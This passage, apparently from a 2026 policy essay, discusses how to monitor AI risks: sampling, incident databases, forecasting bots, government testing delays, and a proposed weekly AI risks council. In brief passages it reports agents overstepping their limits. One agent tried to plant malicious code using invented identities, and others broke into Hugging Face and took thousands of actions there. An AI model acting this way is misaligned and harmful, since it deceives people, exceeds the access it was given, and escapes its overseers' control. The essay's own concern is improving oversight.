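Sentinel sites give a distorted picture if the people who come to them are unrepresentative. In 2007 India cut its estimate of people living with HIV from more than five million to about two and a half million. The earlier estimate had relied heavily on clinics whose patients were more likely to be infected than the general population. Much of the correction came from a household survey that tested about 100,000 randomly chosen people.

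Random sampling keeps analysts' assumptions about where to look from biasing the search, but it is poor at finding rare things. Suppose an office briefly tests a random sample of 300 of the many thousands of modified open models posted online. If one model in 100 has some dangerous trait, the sample will contain at least one such model 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If one in 10,000 has it, the chance is only 3 per cent.

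Sampling also requires a list to draw from. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Download counts help a little. CAISI noted in its evaluation that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age. But a company that downloads a model once may run it for a million customers.

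Rotation suits places that take time to understand. The analyst spends nearly three hours on one place each week, rather than 17 minutes on each of ten. An event then goes unexamined for about five weeks on average, and ten at worst. That is slow for AI, where open models can catch up in about two months. The case for rotation rests more on this kind of arithmetic than on trials. The share of time has to be fixed in advance, though, because in a busy week a manager will find something more urgent at the centre, as the US Army did on the Mexican border.

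Incident databases take the least analyst time because someone else has already collected the reports. In an hour, an analyst can use the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor to cover hundreds of organisations. But the entries come mostly from press reports, so they seldom appear before press coverage. The Medicare breach could hardly have appeared in either database before September, when the Australian government itself found out.

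### AI systems as first readers

AI can read far more than an analyst can. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) suggested that AI could be particularly valuable on regions and topics that intelligence services usually give little attention, but concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises. AI systems have become much better at forecasting in the year and a half since.

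Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they trailed by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar result on a different set of questions, against forecasters with exceptional records.

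An office can't match the professionals' quality by adding more bots. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots, their combined forecast trailed the professionals by 12 points per question. The best individual professionals still beat every bot.

These contests test only part of a first reader's job, because people at Metaculus write the questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the bots only estimate the answers. In February 2017, a good bot could probably have given a sensible estimate of how likely the Houthis were to send explosive boats against merchant ships, as Vice Admiral Donegan feared, but it would have been harder to think of that question after reading about one damaged frigate.

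Raven Sentry came closer to the real job of warning. Intelligence officers at the American-led NATO headquarters in Kabul began building it in 2019, when troops were leaving Afghanistan and fewer analysts and aircraft were available to warn of insurgent attacks on government centres. In *Raven Sentry*, Spahr (2024) describes how the team studied past attacks and listed the signs that had come before them, such as movement along old infiltration routes or markets closing early. Software then watched for those signs in 17 commercial and open sources, including satellite images and news reports. Usually several signs had to coincide before the software issued a warning. Background conditions also affected the risk, since attacks were more likely on dry nights with little moon and a temperature above 4°C.

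In tests, Raven Sentry's warnings matched more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, mostly with over 48 hours' notice. By October 2020 analysts put its accuracy at about 70 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret because Spahr, who took part in the project, does not define accuracy or count the false alarms. The team deliberately accepted false alarms, as doctors do in cancer screening, and treated each warning as a reason for an analyst to check a particular square kilometre, which is the right way to use a tool meant for initial sorting.

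The software is limited in the ways that matter most for peripheral places. The engineers found past attacks through press reports, reasoning that an attack large enough for the press would also show up on satellite images. The software therefore learned from events that had already drawn attention, and not from attacks in districts without reporters. It also relied on repetition, since some attacks used the same places, season and weapons as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s. A new AI capability has no such history, and Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that in some regions nobody collects usable data.

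People can also come to trust a screening tool too much. Spahr cites experiments in which radiologists followed AI recommendations that researchers had deliberately made wrong. In Kabul, each new rotation of analysts had to learn Raven Sentry's weaknesses, and engineers had to keep adjusting it as the sources changed. An opponent who knows what the software looks for can evade it, much as Iraqi insurgents burned tyres to blind American aircraft sensors.

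Today's language models have a large advantage over Raven Sentry because they can follow a general instruction without years of examples. A model told to read every new AI paper and flag any agent that did something its task did not require would have had a good chance of finding page 15 of the ROME paper the week it appeared. It could not have found the Medicare breach that June, because nobody had published anything about it.

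### Who watches what in 2026

Several organisations already divide the work of watching AI, though nobody planned the division.

| Watcher | Main subject | When outsiders learn the result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (British government) | Strongest closed models, especially hacking; the lag of open models | Usually within weeks of a launch |
| CAISI (US government) | Leading Chinese models | One to seven weeks after release, until it stopped publishing |
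| METR (non-profit) | How much AI speeds up AI research, with access inside Anthropic | Up to four months later, with redactions |
| Epoch AI (research institute) | Trends across developers, including the open-weight lag | Continuously |
| Artificial Analysis and Arena (benchmarking firms) | General ability of most prominent models | Within about a day |
| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | Harms and near misses | After the press reports them |

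Sarma and colleagues add Apollo Research and RAND to the independent evaluators and recommend that governments and philanthropists pay for more of this work.

Monitoring organisations concentrate on the strongest models. At least two outside organisations tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking, for example. American tests of Chinese models also focus on the leaders. Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were each close to the best Chinese or open model at the time. ROME never ranked near the top of either group. Hobbyists' discoveries have no obvious route to these organisations, and other specialists cover AI in weapons.

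By the reasoning above, the next organisation to start watching AI should mostly look beyond the leading laboratories, provided that the existing ones share what they find. That condition now holds less well than it did. Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

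CAISI's published work was useful because it corrected developers' own claims. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI (2026) used tests it had fixed in advance, some of them secret, and found a gap of about eight months. An analyst who trusted DeepSeek's figure would have overrated the company in April and had less time for everyone else.

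### From release to first test

Commercial ratings of new models appear almost at once. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, came out on a Thursday in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported its ranking on Arena the next day. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, scores from Artificial Analysis were available at launch, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). These ratings measure how useful a model is for coding or answering questions, and a high score is a reason to check the model more closely for dangers.

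Tests of dangerous abilities take longer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, but it gives the company's market value as of 17 July, so it was probably published at least a month after the release. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after that model's release.

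| Model | Release | Government test published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 or later | 22 days or more |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 17 to 47 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | About 2 weeks |

The last row obscures an important difference in when testers get access to a model, because AISI had finished its runs on GPT-6.2 Astra by 13 November. Leading American developers can let the institutes test a model before or around launch, and may switch off its outer safeguards so that testers see its full ability. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that an American order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before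 release. The request has little force for developers in Beijing, so CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 after its public release.

Kimi K3 was a partial exception. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on the 27th. The joint assessment appeared four days before that date, so Moonshot could still have withheld the weights if the result had been alarming. The testers had time for only a few evaluations. Kimi K3 did not achieve full control of a target program in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. It completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, *The Last Ones*, in one of ten attempts.

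Moonshot left a similar gap of twelve days between offering Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and publishing its weights on 4 November. Four days later, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing. If American testers used the October gap, the public has had no way to benefit. A convention that open-weight developers wait two weeks between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights would be a small burden on them and would give testers time to act on an early warning.

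Quick tests can also measure the wrong things. According to the House committee's report, the behaviour and security of Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Its chairmen want to limit the use of these models, so its claim calls for some caution, but the general point holds for any developer. For example, a test of hacking ability will not reveal that an agent mines cryptocurrency when left alone.

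### A weekly council

In August 2026 Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposed bringing the separate pieces of information together in one room. Her essay, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), was partly a response to two incidents that summer. An Anthropic agent had tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using invented identities to trick a person into running it. OpenAI agents under evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and taken more than 17,000 actions there before the company contained them. OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents were responsible.

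Easterly wants the US government to convene a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the frontier laboratories and senior intelligence and security officials. The members would review incidents, near misses and newly found capabilities in closed and open models, including foreign ones. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true. Each meeting would end with a classified assessment that set out the evidence on both sides, the gaps in it and the steps to take. The assessment would go to one White House official who could order more testing or an emergency response, or take the matter to the president. Easterly argues that this needs no new agency or law.

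The best part of the plan is that it makes a single official accountable. Nobody acted on the Korean warning of November 1950, and nobody acted on Ukraine's offer of interceptor drones until the war with Iran had begun. Weekly meetings would also be fast enough for the short gaps before open-weight releases. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was too slow for those gaps, since it came sixteen weeks after the date it assessed.

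However, a central body is easier to influence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISI, which has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. A council that reported to the White House by design would be even less protected from an administration that wanted good news about American companies or bad news about Chinese ones.

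Another difficulty is that laboratory staff with seats would be helping to judge incidents that their own employers had caused, though they know the most about the evidence. They would also know far more about their own models than about Alibaba's or a hobbyist's, so discussion would drift towards the leading laboratories unless someone had the job of bringing reports from elsewhere. Discussing a different neglected source each week would be an easy precaution.

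Easterly's question about the most dangerous plausible explanation helps prevent complacency, but asking it every week will produce many false alarms. The official who receives them may start to take them less seriously, as people do with tornado warnings in areas where most warnings have been wrong. The council could reduce this problem by giving each assessment a probability and later publishing its track record.

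Secrecy is the most serious practical objection. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August. A classified assessment can't reach the hospital, water company or foreign government that has to install the protections, and researchers outside government can't correct it. The council could keep its sources secret and still publish a page naming the capability and the defence against it. Britain's NCSC did something close to this in its advice to network operators on 1 December.
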